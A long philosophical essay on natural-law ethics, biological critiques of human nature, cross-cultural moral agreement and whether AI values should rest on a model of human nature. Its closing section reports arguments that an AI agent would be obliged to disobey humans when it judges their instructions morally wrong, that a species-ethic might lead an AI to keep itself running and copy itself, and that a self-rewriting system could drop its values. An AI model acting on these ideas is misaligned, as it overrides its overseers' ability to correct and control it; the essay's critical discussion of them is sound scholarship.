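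Their conclusion about Aquinas seems right, but almost anyone could accept humble naturalism as they define it. Butler would have, and Kant might have when he wrote about the duties of beings who fall ill and need help. Thompson may not qualify as clearly as one would expect, because he denies that our basic moral knowledge is biological. He argues that people know some things about human beings from within. A hungry woman knows she is hungry without observing herself. She can also work out that hunger belongs to the human life-form, since it couldn't be peculiar to one person. A Martian would have to observe people to learn the same fact. Thompson suggests that moral knowledge might likewise be knowledge of the human life-form that doesn't come from observing people.

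This brings Thompson closer to Aquinas than an interest in biology does, because Aquinas also says that people know the first precepts naturally, without research. If Thompson is right, his view also helps Finnis, because grasping a basic good directly is already a way of knowing what human beings are.

Thompson and Aquinas disagree about how far morality extends. Thompson is willing to say that justice might have no place in the life of intelligent Martians, and that Callicles might be right about them. For Aquinas, human beings are inclined to live in society and avoid offending others because they are rational, so he would presumably expect rational Martians to have the same inclination. He also holds that every creature falls under the eternal law. Aquinas could say that Martians who lived without justice were doing wrong, while on Thompson's view a human visitor could say only that they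 lived differently.

Aquinas also offers the rational wolf an answer that Foot lacks. He thinks a wolf with a rational soul would be a different kind of creature, not a complete wolf with an extra power. Its reason would be a share in the plan by which God governs everything. If it asked why it should obey that plan, it would be using an ability that gets its authority from the plan. Asla and Paladino rightly say that no compromise is possible about whether such a God exists, and a rational wolf that doesn't believe in him would find this answer no better than Foot's.

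A believer has another advantage when virtue requires great sacrifice. Geach said that people need virtues as bees need stings, even though a bee may die when it stings. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot discusses letters by people the Nazis had condemned to death, including one in which a farm boy from the Sudetenland told his parents that he and a friend were to die for refusing to join the SS. Foot thinks that such people acted well and couldn't have found happiness by giving in. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, a sympathetic study, goes further and argues that being good as a member of one's kind is inseparable from what is good for one. The boy's parents might have found this hard to accept. Aquinas can say that complete happiness was never available in this life and that God can still give it to the boy. Foot can only say that the boy had no way of living well that was worth having, which may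 be true but is much less consoling.

Foot can explain what is wrong with joining the SS without first proving that God exists, and she avoids Suárez's problem of saying what a command adds to an act that is already bad. Her standard doesn't depend on a maker's purposes either. Thompson remarks that even if God had created an animal because he wanted plenty of pink fur along the banks of a river in Pittsburgh, this wouldn't tell us what the fur does for the animal. Similarly, we can find out what promises do for human beings whether or not anyone designed human beings to make them. But Aquinas had a reason to expect that a life in accordance with human nature would be good, since he thought a good God had planned it. Foot has to argue for this one virtue at a time, by looking at how human beings live.

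## Whether biology leaves a human nature that can be a standard

Foot's argument depends on facts about how human beings live. Aquinas, Butler and the Jesuit textbooks likewise assume that human beings share a nature and that people can find out what it is. Since Darwin, several biologists and philosophers of biology have denied this. One of them, Michael Ghiselin, wrote in 1997 that human nature is "a superstition".

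### Hull's argument from descent

Many of these critics rely on an article that the American philosopher David Hull published in 1986. Hull argues against the idea that a species is like a chemical element. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it comes from, and nothing else is gold. If species worked this way, there would be a set of traits that every human being must have and that only human beings have. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, calls this view the essentialist notion of human nature. Philosophers and scientists have suggested language, reason, humour and the knowledge of death as such traits.

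Hull's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A species is a lineage, a population that continues through time by descent and changes as it goes. An animal belongs to it because of where it comes from, not because of its traits.
2. Members of a species vary, and evolution depends on their doing so. A mutation, an injury or an unusual upbringing can remove almost any trait from an animal that still belongs to the species.
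3. Now and then all the members of a species, and no other animals, may share some trait. But Hull says such cases are "temporary, contingent and relatively rare".
4. So there is no trait that an animal must have in order to be human.

A visitor from another planet who talked and joked exactly as we do would therefore not be human, while a girl who never learns to speak is. The timing of human evolution raises another problem for the traits usually said to make us human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, *Homo sapiens* may have existed for a long time before people used symbols, made complex tools and hunted in coordinated groups. If so, none of these abilities can be what made the earliest members of the species human.

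One could reply that being human requires having enough traits from a list, but no particular trait. Hull answers that traits vary together in countless ways, so anyone who looks only at these patterns can divide the same animals into species however they like. Elliott Sober had made a related point in 1980. *What's Left of Human Nature?*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes his point as the claim that species lack the universal traits that would let biologists make universal predictions about their members.

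This is a serious problem for Aristotle's function argument, which depends on finding an activity peculiar to human beings, but less so for a defence that relies on reason's directing role. The harder case is a person who doesn't have reason, such as a baby born without most of her brain. Aquinas can say that she has a rational soul that her body prevents from working. Biological evidence can't refute this, but it doesn't support it either, since it shows only that she shares her ancestry with other people.

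Natural lawyers often say that such a child has the same dignity as anyone else because she shares our nature. Hull asks why people must all be essentially the same to have human rights. The question is a good one, because a father owes his three children equal care whether or not he has established that they are alike.

### Kitcher's dilemma

Suppose biologists did find a human essence. Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher of science, argued in *Essence and perfection* (1999) that it would still not explain what is good for us. His main target was the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka, who held that the best human life develops human nature to a high degree. The argument is a dilemma:

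1. A theory that explains the human good by human nature must say what belongs to that nature.
2. If it does so without relying on any beliefs about value, nothing ensures that the properties it picks out are worth developing.
3. If it uses beliefs about value to pick them out, it assumes the values it is supposed to explain.

Necessary properties are easy to find, but many are useless as a standard. Every human being necessarily takes up space, for example, but nobody lives better by taking up more of it. Hurka therefore counted only those essential properties that human beings have as living things, which excludes taking up space because stones do that too. But one may suspect that he added this condition because it gives a better list. If Hull is right, the first alternative is even less promising, because descent is then the only thing that makes someone human, and a person can't improve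 his life by having more of it.

The dilemma most damages a theory on which human nature is the only source of value and people can identify it whatever their values. It does less harm to a theory like Murphy's, in which observing people and deciding how to live can each correct the other. Doctors similarly classify conditions as diseases partly because of the suffering they cause, but can still discover that a painless condition, such as high blood pressure, is dangerous. Foot and Thompson also accept that their idea of human nature is evaluative from the start, so they can't offer it as independent proof to someone who doubts their values.

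### Machery's field guide

Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, accepts Hull's argument against essences but still thinks there is a human nature. He defines it as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. Describing it is like describing birds in a field guide. Human nature in this sense includes walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, fear at unexpected noises and the care of children by both parents. These properties need not be universal, unique to humans or permanent.

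A property is on the list only if most people have it and evolution explains why it is common. The belief that water is wet fails the second condition. People need an evolved sense of touch to acquire it, but they learn it from experience, and it isn't a modified version of an older trait. Shame probably passes, because it seems to have developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes.

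Neither condition requires the property to do anyone any good. Machery even includes traits that spread by chance or as by-products of something useful. He says that human nature in his sense is not normative and that there is nothing wrong with lacking part of it. A woman who can't feel fear because of a brain injury may well need help, but that is because she might step in front of a lorry, not because most people feel fear. Bias against outsiders, which Machery uses as an example, would count as part of human nature on the same terms as looking after one's children, while literacy and the abolition of slavery would not count.

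Machery's definition also excludes traits that differ between men and women, since most people do not have them. Pregnancy is therefore not part of human nature on his definition, a result most natural-law theorists would not expect. He admits that one could include such traits, as field guides do when they show both the male and the female bird, but he wants a term for what people have in common.

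Machery considers the objection that his notion of human nature is a "Canada-dry" one, something that looks like human nature but isn't. He concedes that it doesn't define human beings, distinguish them from other animals or say what a normal one is like. He thinks it is still useful, because calling a trait part of human nature rules out explaining it by culture alone. That is a sensible answer for a psychologist, but the roles he gives up include the one that natural-law ethics needs. Even the explanatory use is disputed, since Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, rejects any account that sorts human traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't.

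### What parental care is for

Biologists do say what traits are *for*, which sounds closer to what natural lawyers want, but the two groups mean different things. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts left more descendants. Philosophers call such an effect a trait's *selected-effect function*. Natural lawyers mean the ends that complete a living thing or make its life go well, though in the heart's case these coincide with its selected-effect function.

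The evolutionary function of parental care can differ from the good that natural lawyers see in it. Parental feeling became common because it helped parents' own genes to survive. A couple who adopt an unrelated baby and bring her up with great affection do not serve that function. A natural lawyer would still find nothing wrong, because the girl is thriving and her parents have one of the main goods of family life.

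A trait can also fulfill its selected-effect function while failing by the natural lawyer's standard. In a comment printed with *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse 2019), the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the burying beetle, which kills some of its larvae and feeds them to the others. This is parental care working as selection shaped it. Among human mothers with twins in a hard winter, a tendency to lose interest in a sickly twin and feed the stronger one might, over many generations, have left more descendants than equal devotion. It is uncertain whether human beings have inherited such a tendency, but if they have, a mother's coldness toward the sickly twin would fulfill its selected-effect function. A natural lawyer would still say that a mother's care is for the good of the child and that the sickly twin is not receiving that care.

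Cronin hoped to find the ends of human appetites by observation. An evolutionary biologist could tell him how parental love became common, but he would still have to decide whether the adopted girl or the sickly twin shows what parental love is for.

### The reply from life-forms

Thompson and Foot can reply that these objections don't apply to their view. Their statements about a life-form are not statistical, so Hull's point that people vary doesn't refute them. The statements are not claims about ancestry either, and Foot did not use "function" to mean the effect for which selection preserved a trait. She would find out what parental care does in human life by looking at how children grow up, and she could count the adoptive couple as good parents without asking about genes.

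This works as a defence, but it makes statements about human life harder to check. Suppose two anthropologists have studied the same valley. One writes that human beings live in peace with their neighbours and that the local feuds are a defect. The other writes that human beings defend their own and that people who refuse to join a feud are defective. Neither counting feuds nor studying the history of the species will settle the disagreement. With Thompson's jellyfish, observers can at least ask whether a tentacle helps the animal to feed and breed. Foot doesn't think survival and reproduction are enough for human beings, so on her view the anthropologists have to discuss what makes a human life good. That brings back the second half of Kitcher's dilemma, because if biological findings can't refute a theory, they can't give it much support either.

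### The reply that biology needs natures

Aristotelians can also ask Machery why generalizations about human beings hold. Aristotle thought we can make them because human beings have the same nature. Machery notes that he reverses this order of explanation, since on his account human beings have a nature in the sense that we can make generalizations about them. A field guide may list robins as having red breasts, but that doesn't explain why one brown chick after another grows up to have one.

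The philosopher of biology Denis Walsh argued in 2006 that evolutionary biology needs something like Aristotle's idea of a nature. On his view, an organism's nature is its capacity to develop into a typical member of its kind, adjusting when conditions change. For example, a child who loses the sight of one eye learns to judge distance in other ways. Walsh thinks biologists have to appeal to such capacities to explain why evolution produces organisms that suit their surroundings. Natures may still help explain how members of a species grow, even though Hull showed that they don't determine which organisms belong to it.

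If Walsh is right, Aristotle's definition of a nature as an inner source of change is more defensible than most critics suppose. But this kind of nature has little moral content. A wasp larva that eats a living caterpillar from the inside is also developing according to its nature. The capacity that turns a human embryo into an adult produces someone who can be spiteful as well as kind, so a moralist still has to choose among natural feelings. The reply shows that human beings have natures, but these are much less informative about how to live than natures as Aquinas understood them.

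### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Another approach is to look for agreement in what people everywhere consider right. Kitcher (2012) suggests why there might be some. He describes ethics as the result of "experiments of living" (Mill's phrase), in which societies have tried for tens of thousands of years to deal with the difficulties of living together. If the difficulties are much the same everywhere, some of the solutions may be too.

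The anthropologists Curry and colleagues tested their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everyone involved can gain. They derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory and predict that people in every society will regard all seven as good.

The researchers used a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions of the world from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographic writing. To be included, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description in the archive and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who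 didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

In the end, 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 of the judgements were favourable.

| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Societies where the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% |
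| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. But according to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The researchers found no society that condemned these behaviours, which is impressive, but they did not find approval of all seven everywhere. The average society had evidence for between four and five. Some of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the seven values. The coding was generous in one respect, because the phrase "property rights" alone counted as approval. The independent reader also often disagreed at first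 about which paragraphs were relevant, especially on dividing resources, where he or she had counted any kind of sharing. But the readers never disagreed about whether a judgement was favourable or unfavourable, so classifying borderline paragraphs differently would hardly have changed the main finding.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to the other 196 societies in the archive, for a total of 256. There was too much text to code by hand, so they used a computer to count words. They and five colleagues listed words and phrases for keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, expanded the lists with a database of related words, and then removed errors, such as words related to the anatomical sense of "member". They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food.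 The results for the original 60 societies agreed well enough with the hand coding for them to consider the method valid.

The larger study is not fully independent of the smaller one, because it uses the same archive and theory and Curry worked on both. A word count shows that an ethnographer used English words for loyalty, which is weaker evidence than a reader's judgement that the people described approve of it. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, have since built a new word list from annotations by many volunteers or paid readers instead of a few experts, but better word lists can't fill gaps in the archive. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, points out that research on ethnographic databases often suffers from missing data and unrepresentative samples.

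### Why agreement doesn't make a standard

Revenge shows how little agreement among societies can prove, by itself, about what is right. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and they cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it. In another survey, 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by a whole family group as legitimate, and 38 considered it a duty. Few natural lawyers would conclude that family vengeance is right, or that it would become right if the other societies accepted it too.

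The raiding clan that is kind at home and merciless to outsiders would score highly on the seven behaviours, and none of the seven rules out what seems wrong with it. Its members help their relatives, fight bravely for the group, obey their chief and divide the loot fairly. They also respect property as the coders defined it, by not stealing "from your group at least".

Moral agreement is more direct evidence about human psychology than about what is right, because shared dispositions could explain it whether or not the shared judgement is true. But shared circumstances could also explain it. People everywhere believe that water is wet because water is the same everywhere, and they may approve of bravery because every society has faced danger and learned what helps. Reaching a moral standard also requires assuming that people's approval makes something right, or is at least evidence that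 it is. Agreement among ten surveyors about the height of a hill is good evidence because the hill affects their instruments. We would need a reason to think that rightness affects moral judgements in a similar way.

Foot could argue that people approve of keeping faith with one another because they need to be able to rely on each other, and that this same need makes it right. The studies support her claim about what people need but not the rest of the argument, and Curry and colleagues would probably reject part of it. When the philosopher David Wong objected that morality also includes ideals of a worthwhile life, they replied that such a life may well include beauty and independence, but that only its cooperative part is moral, and that we can tell good ways of living from bad ones "however fulfilling each may be". Natural lawyers, by contrast, hold that acting well and living a fulfilled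 human life belong together.

The seven behaviours also don't settle what to do when they conflict. Wong recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, but their method couldn't measure this. Aquinas expected roughly this pattern of agreement on general principles and disagreement about particular cases. The data fit his view and Kitcher's experiments of living equally well.

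### What would count against each side

Hull would be wrong if biologists found a trait so essential that a child of human parents born without it would not be human. Such a discovery is very unlikely, and it would help natural lawyers less than they might hope, because the trait could be a stretch of DNA with no bearing on how anyone should live.

They would gain far more from a result that answered Kitcher. Suppose biologists who disagreed about ethics used a test that never mentioned value to draw up an account of human nature, and the account included understanding, friendship and the care of children but left out spite and hatred of outsiders. Suppose the test also gave equally sensible results for wolves and oaks. It would then be hard to say that someone had chosen the test to get the answer they wanted.

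Nature-based views are most vulnerable to evidence about what people need. Foot thinks human beings can't live well unless they can trust one another's word. Suppose ethnographers described a society in which promises counted for nothing, yet people had secure childhoods, close friendships and help when they were ill. Even if every other society valued promises highly, Foot would have to either give up her claim or insist that these contented people were defective human beings. If she insisted on that, it would be hard to see how her account of human nature was still based on the way human beings live.

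## Whether an AI system's values should be derived from a model of human nature

Developers who train an AI system to help people have to give it some idea of what is good for those people. This is part of *alignment*, the work of making an AI system act on the values or aims intended for it. Natural-law ethics seems useful here because its standard doesn't depend on what a particular user wants, though its arguments are about human beings rather than AI systems.

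### Three things human nature could do

Deriving an AI system's values from human nature could mean any of three things. The system could use human nature to work out what is good for the people it serves. Developers could model the system's own character on human nature, trying to give it something like human patience and compassion. Or human nature could be the standard of right action for the system itself, as natural-law writers think it is for humans.

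Knowing a creature's nature in order to treat it well is different from taking that nature as the standard for one's own conduct. A vet can't treat a horse well without knowing that horses need company and can't vomit, but nobody thinks she should have a horse's temperament or that she acts rightly when she acts as a healthy horse would.

| Use of human nature | Natural-law premise behind it | What is still missing |
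|---|---|---|
| Guide to what is good for the people the system serves | What is good for a living thing depends on what kind of thing it is | A way to tell real needs from mere tendencies, and something that makes the system serve them |
| Pattern for the system's character | The virtues are qualities human beings need in order to live well | A reason to think the same qualities suit something that isn't human |
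| Standard of the system's own right action | Acts are right when they fit the nature of the one who acts | A reason to judge the system by our nature and not by its own |

Natural-law writers give the most support to using human nature as a guide to what is good for people. Aquinas, Finnis and Foot disagree about how we learn what that good is, but all three think it depends on what human beings are. An assistant trained on such an account wouldn't need a nature or character of its own to apply it. For example, the account would help it decide how to respond when a widower asks for forty recipes for one and mentions that he hasn't spoken to anybody since Sunday.

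Foot's account of the virtues gives some support for modeling an AI system's character on human character. She argued that human beings need promises, and therefore need people who keep them. If a dying woman asks an assistant to send her children a letter on every birthday, she needs it to be as reliable as a brother who had promised to do the same. Her need is a good reason to make assistants reliable, but an assistant that failed to send the letters wouldn't be a defective human being. Other virtues carry over less well. Temperance, for example, orders desires for food, drink and sex, which a chatbot doesn't have.

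The proposal to judge the system's own conduct by human nature sounds most like natural law, but natural law supports it least. Aquinas says that what is good for a thing is what suits its own form, and Foot judges wolves by how wolves live. Human nature is a standard for us because it is our own nature. By the same reasoning, an AI system should be judged by its own nature, but it may not have one in Aristotle's sense of an inner source of movement and rest. Aristotle's example of a thing without such a source is a bed, which gets its purpose from the carpenter. If AI systems are like beds in this respect, natural-law writers can judge the people who make and use them, but the systems themselves don't act rightly or wrongly.

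One could reply that if an AI system really understands and chooses, Vázquez's standard of rational nature "insofar as it is rational" might apply to it as well as to us. But then the system would share this standard with human beings, and developers wouldn't need a model of human nature to state it.

### Preferences and coherent extrapolated volition

The usual alternative is to align AI systems with what people want. In a 2026 essay, a writer in the tradition of Aquinas who posts online as hagen b argues that preferences can't be the foundation of an AI system's values. They conflict with one another and change with mood and with how a question is worded. People also want things that harm them or wrong others. A system that infers a person's preferences by watching them instead of asking may describe those preferences more accurately, but they will still be unstable and sometimes harmful.

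A more sophisticated proposal is to correct the preferences first. In *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, the system would be guided by what humanity would choose after learning more, thinking faster, spending longer growing up together and becoming "more the people we wished we were". The essay argues that this is circular, because deciding which changes would improve people requires a standard of what is worth knowing and what makes someone better. If that standard is itself a preference, the proposal explains preferences by other preferences, and if it isn't, the system's values are based on something other than preferences.

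This objection only partly succeeds. A woman who stops wanting the prawns when she learns that they sat in a hot car all afternoon has corrected her preference without any theory of flourishing. And Yudkowsky can say that people supply the standard themselves, since he refers to the people *we wished* we were. But he can't promise that the result will be good. Members of the raiding clan that is kind at home and merciless to outsiders might wish they were more merciless, and knowing more might only make them better at raiding. Anyone who thinks the clan would still be wrong needs a standard that doesn't depend on its members' wishes.

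An account of human flourishing has a similar problem, though. Kitcher asked how anyone could identify the part of human nature worth developing without already relying on beliefs about value. People who replace "what we would want if we were better" with "what fulfils our nature" have to answer him, and the essay's examples don't. In one, a father teaching his daughter to draw tells her that a triangle ought to have three straight sides. He is right, but this gives her no reason to draw a triangle if she would rather draw a square. In another, a heart that fails to circulate blood is defective whatever anybody prefers. Foot had already shown the same of an oak's roots, and the hard part was getting from such a defect to a reason for acting. The essay leaves the moral "ought" for a sequel.

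In the comments, one reader also asked how anybody could find an objective ground when no knowledge is properly objective. hagen b's reply, which seems sufficient, was that objectivity here requires only that something independent of us determines whether our beliefs are true, so we can be wrong about flourishing just as we can be wrong about physics.

Another reader pointed out that one part or activity of a living thing can have several functions. Leg muscles help to circulate the blood, bones store calcium and produce blood cells, and eating and sex also help to maintain social bonds. The reader also thought that human culture would be poorer if everyone's mind worked the same way. The reply was that several overlapping functions are still functions, and that natural law allows for variation within a nature. This is correct, but it doesn't help when the functions conflict. A man who asks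 an assistant whether to break his diet at his sister's wedding already knows that food affects his health and that meals bring families together.

A third exchange was about what the system would aim at. One commenter suspected that the essay treated particular values as scientific findings for a machine to pursue. The author denied this, and said that alignment should consist in the system's "orientation" toward what is the case, including what is good for people. A list of goods to pursue has well-known faults, since people rank the goods differently and a system can satisfy the wording of the list without doing anyone any good. But knowing what is good for someone is different from being disposed to promote it. A swindler who preys on widowers, for example, has to understand loneliness, but uses that understanding to exploit them. This example is a fair test of the Thomist doctrine that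 truth is convertible with the good, which the sequel is supposed to rely on.

The essay also argues that an objective standard would give people something to appeal to if someone with a hostile agenda took control of a powerful system. They could say that he had got the human good wrong, but the standard wouldn't stop him. Developers can only train a system on somebody's account of human nature, and whoever controls the training can change that account.

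### Who decides what flourishing is

In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues accept flourishing as an aim but worry about who will define it. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare alignment research with psychology in the decades when it concentrated on mental illness. Researchers have learned how to make AI systems refuse dangerous requests, but a system that refuses all of them can still flatter its users. *Positive Alignment* therefore argues for AI systems that also support human flourishing, which in current research includes physical and mental health, meaning, character and close relationships.

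Finnis would recognize that list. But Laukkonen and his co-authors don't want AI systems to impose one ideal of the good life, and they think users and communities should decide what a system aims at. They distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Suppose a man has asked his AI assistant to help him stop gambling. He has authorized it to remind him of this when he asks about betting odds. If the company behind the assistant had instead decided by itself that gambling was bad for him and steered him away without telling him, he could reasonably complain, even if the company was right.

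The position is a compromise between an objective account of flourishing and deference to preferences, and the two can conflict. Laukkonen and colleagues allow that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, and for those people the account of flourishing has no effect. A natural lawyer may not mind this much, because Finnis counts using one's own intelligence to decide how to live as a basic good. An assistant that ran a man's life for him, however wisely, would deprive him of part of his good. But this defence works best for choices that mainly affect the chooser. If the raiders explain that raiding is how they flourish, that doesn't make it acceptable for an assistant to plan a raid. The paper's definition also requires a system to remain safe and cooperative, which would presumably rule out helping them, but this limit doesn't come from the users' own idea of a good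 life.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, was published by the Holy See on 25 May and also discusses who sets the values, in section 107. Section 99 is about what AI lacks, and section 113 is about one faculty becoming the measure of everything. Section 113 concerns human life and isn't a rule for building AI, so it doesn't support basing an AI system's standard on the whole of human nature rather than on reason alone. Someone can believe that people live badly when they measure everything by a single faculty without believing that a machine should have, or imitate, the others. If AI lacks something that belongs to human beings, as Leo writes in section 99, that is a reason to doubt that human nature could be the standard of its conduct, though not a reason to keep it ignorant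 of what people need.

An earlier attempt to find values for AI in human nature, Hou and Green's *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023), drew partly on Aquinas. It starts from what the human species needs to go on existing and arrives at five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Hou and Green argue that it would be absurd to reject any of these, because people who valued the opposite would die out and leave nobody to value anything. They find all five in one passage of Aquinas, evidently I-II 94.2, on the three groups of inclinations.

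The list helps identify large dangers, such as AI systems that make a biological attack easier or draw people away from their families. It is less useful for judging how individuals are treated, because Hou and Green apply the values to groups. A society that enslaved a tenth of its people could still survive for centuries, educate its children and discover many truths. Hou and Green accept that the values must be made much more specific before a developer can use them, and that different societies will interpret them differently.

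Hou and Green also describe their theory as a "species-ethic" and say that an AI agent might have different values. They suggest that every species has its own foundational values, typically to survive and reproduce. The principle that a thing's good depends on its own nature can therefore lead away from human values when the thing isn't human. If we applied the same method to an AI system that had a nature, we might conclude that it ought to keep itself running and make copies of itself, which is close to what many safety researchers fear most.

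### What a model of human behaviour would copy

Developers could also let a system learn human nature from what people say and do. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) calls this *mimetic* alignment and contrasts it with *anchored* alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to values such as honesty, fairness or health. A machine with mimetic honesty would be only as honest as the average person.

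An AI system that learns its values from human behaviour can also learn human faults. After Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter, people sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in the same way, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right because the pedestrians around it did, but on a crowded street in New York it might have learned to shove. A faithful copy of human behaviour would also include faults that are harder to see. People who cheat tend to forget inconvenient facts afterwards, and people judge an act more harshly when they dislike its outcome.

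Counting opinions doesn't solve the problem. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. One group of researchers used the answers to work out which choice would win a vote. Kim and colleagues reply that voting may be the best way to make political decisions but is a poor test of what is right. A majority can choose wrongly, as Pennsylvania's constitutional convention did in 1837 when it decided by 77 votes to 45 to deny black men the vote.

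The general difficulty is the gap between "is" and "ought". Kim and his co-authors object to closing it with the premise that machines ought to have our values, because people don't even want to have the values they observe in one another. For example, a shopkeeper whose staff steal a little from the till doesn't want an automated till that also steals.

This is a strong objection to deriving a system's values from human nature as Machery defines it, since his list includes bias against outsiders. It doesn't apply to Aquinas or Butler, who never suggested copying what most people do. They would want the system to learn from a human nature in good order. But the developers would have to decide which tendencies are in good order, and they couldn't learn this from a collection of human writing alone, however large, because it contains both the raiders' songs and their victims' complaints.

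Even a correct account of the human good would leave out part of morality. In a 2020 survey of possible targets for AI alignment, the philosopher Iason Gabriel saw much to recommend in objective well-being, since a system that served people's real interests wouldn't help them harm themselves. But he thought the account was incomplete, because something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it. Stealing may benefit a thief, and a society may avoid a riot by punishing an innocent man.

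The essay answers that the thief and the society both act against somebody's good, and that the human good rules out using an innocent person as a mere means before any weighing begins. That may well be true, but this principle about how to treat people doesn't follow from a list of what is good for them. Finnis added nine requirements to his seven goods for much the same reason. A developer who has only a list of goods can't tell a system whose good to serve when there isn't enough for everybody.

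### Whether reason alone would bind an AI system

Kant held that the moral law applies to every rational being, human or not. If he was right and an AI system can be a rational agent, the same law would apply to it as to humans, and nobody would have to derive that law from a model of human nature.

Kim and his co-authors give a formal principle of this sort, which resembles Kant's universal law. Whether a reason is good doesn't depend on who has it, so an agent who takes certain reasons to justify an act must accept that they would justify it for anyone. Their example is stealing a watch from a shop. Let C₁(a) mean that agent a would like an item on display, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that a will steal it. The thief's plan is then:

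(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A(a)

The arrow means that a takes the reasons on the left to justify the act on the right. The plan is ethical only if this holds:

◇ₐ P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) )

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it. The thief must therefore be able to rationally believe that he could still get away with the watch if everyone with the same reasons acted as he does. He can't rationally believe this, because the shop would install better security.

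The formula contains no model of human nature, but people who use it need to know a good deal about human beings, including what shopkeepers do when they lose stock. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that combines a test derived from reason with facts learned from observation. Elizondo finds much the same division in Kant. The formula also presupposes an agent who takes reasons to justify an act. If an AI system doesn't do this, developers can still use the test as a rule for its behaviour, but the developers, not the system, have the obligation.

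In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers two ways an AI system might come to share our morality without being forced to. One depends on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If these are like mathematical truths, then humans, extraterrestrials and AI systems could all discover them, whatever their natures. She gives this only "a decent chance", because it is uncertain what the truths are and how anyone discovers them, and because an agent can recognize an obligation without fulfilling it. She also accepts that an AI agent would be morally obliged to disobey us if our instructions conflicted with moral truth.

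Her version of realism is closer to Kant's than to Aquinas's. Natural-law writers also believe in objective moral truths, but they think many of these truths depend on the kind of being they apply to. A duty to eat sensibly, for example, doesn't apply to something that doesn't eat. The conclusion about disobedience is risky in practice, because a system that was mistaken about the moral truth might disobey as confidently as one that was right.

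The other possibility is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins developed similar bodies separately because both have to move through water. In the same way, any intelligent beings that have to cooperate may arrive at similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. AI systems might also absorb such norms from human writing. Sekatskaya acknowledges that a system able to rewrite itself could delete them as soon as it no longer needed humans. She compares this with offering people a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop them caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and she thinks an AI agent could likewise refuse to delete values that were really its own. In her view, this requires people to recognize such agents' rights and not to impose values on them by threats.

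The pill example explains why someone who already cares would go on caring, but it gives us no reason to expect that an AI system would care in the first place. Convergence doesn't give us one either. The raiding clan's rule against killing its own members has not protected its neighbours. A similar rule among AI systems would protect human beings only if the systems counted us as part of their group, and continued to do so when cooperating with us no longer benefited them.

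### How developers describe the source of a model's values

*Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes good values as care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules in most cases, and compares this with trusting experienced professionals to work without a checklist. Aristotle also thought that acting well takes practical wisdom as well as good aims.

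Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" about Claude because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much of the training material is human writing, and because it thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable. In the version dated January 2026, Anthropic also hopes that AI models can "embody the best in humanity". This comes closest to using human nature as the pattern for a system's character, but it uses only part of human nature, which somebody has to select.

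The same document refers to the creation of "non-human entities", and Claude's difference from humans affects what Anthropic asks of it. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because flawed training may have given it harmful values or mistaken beliefs. Anthropic thinks a good person would accept this *in Claude's position*. A good person in an ordinary human position might rightly resist a company that claimed the power to correct her values, so here a human ideal of goodness leads to a different conclusion when applied to something that isn't human.

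Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' deep interests but also to treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* makes a similar compromise, and both are hard to maintain when a user plainly wants something that is bad for him.

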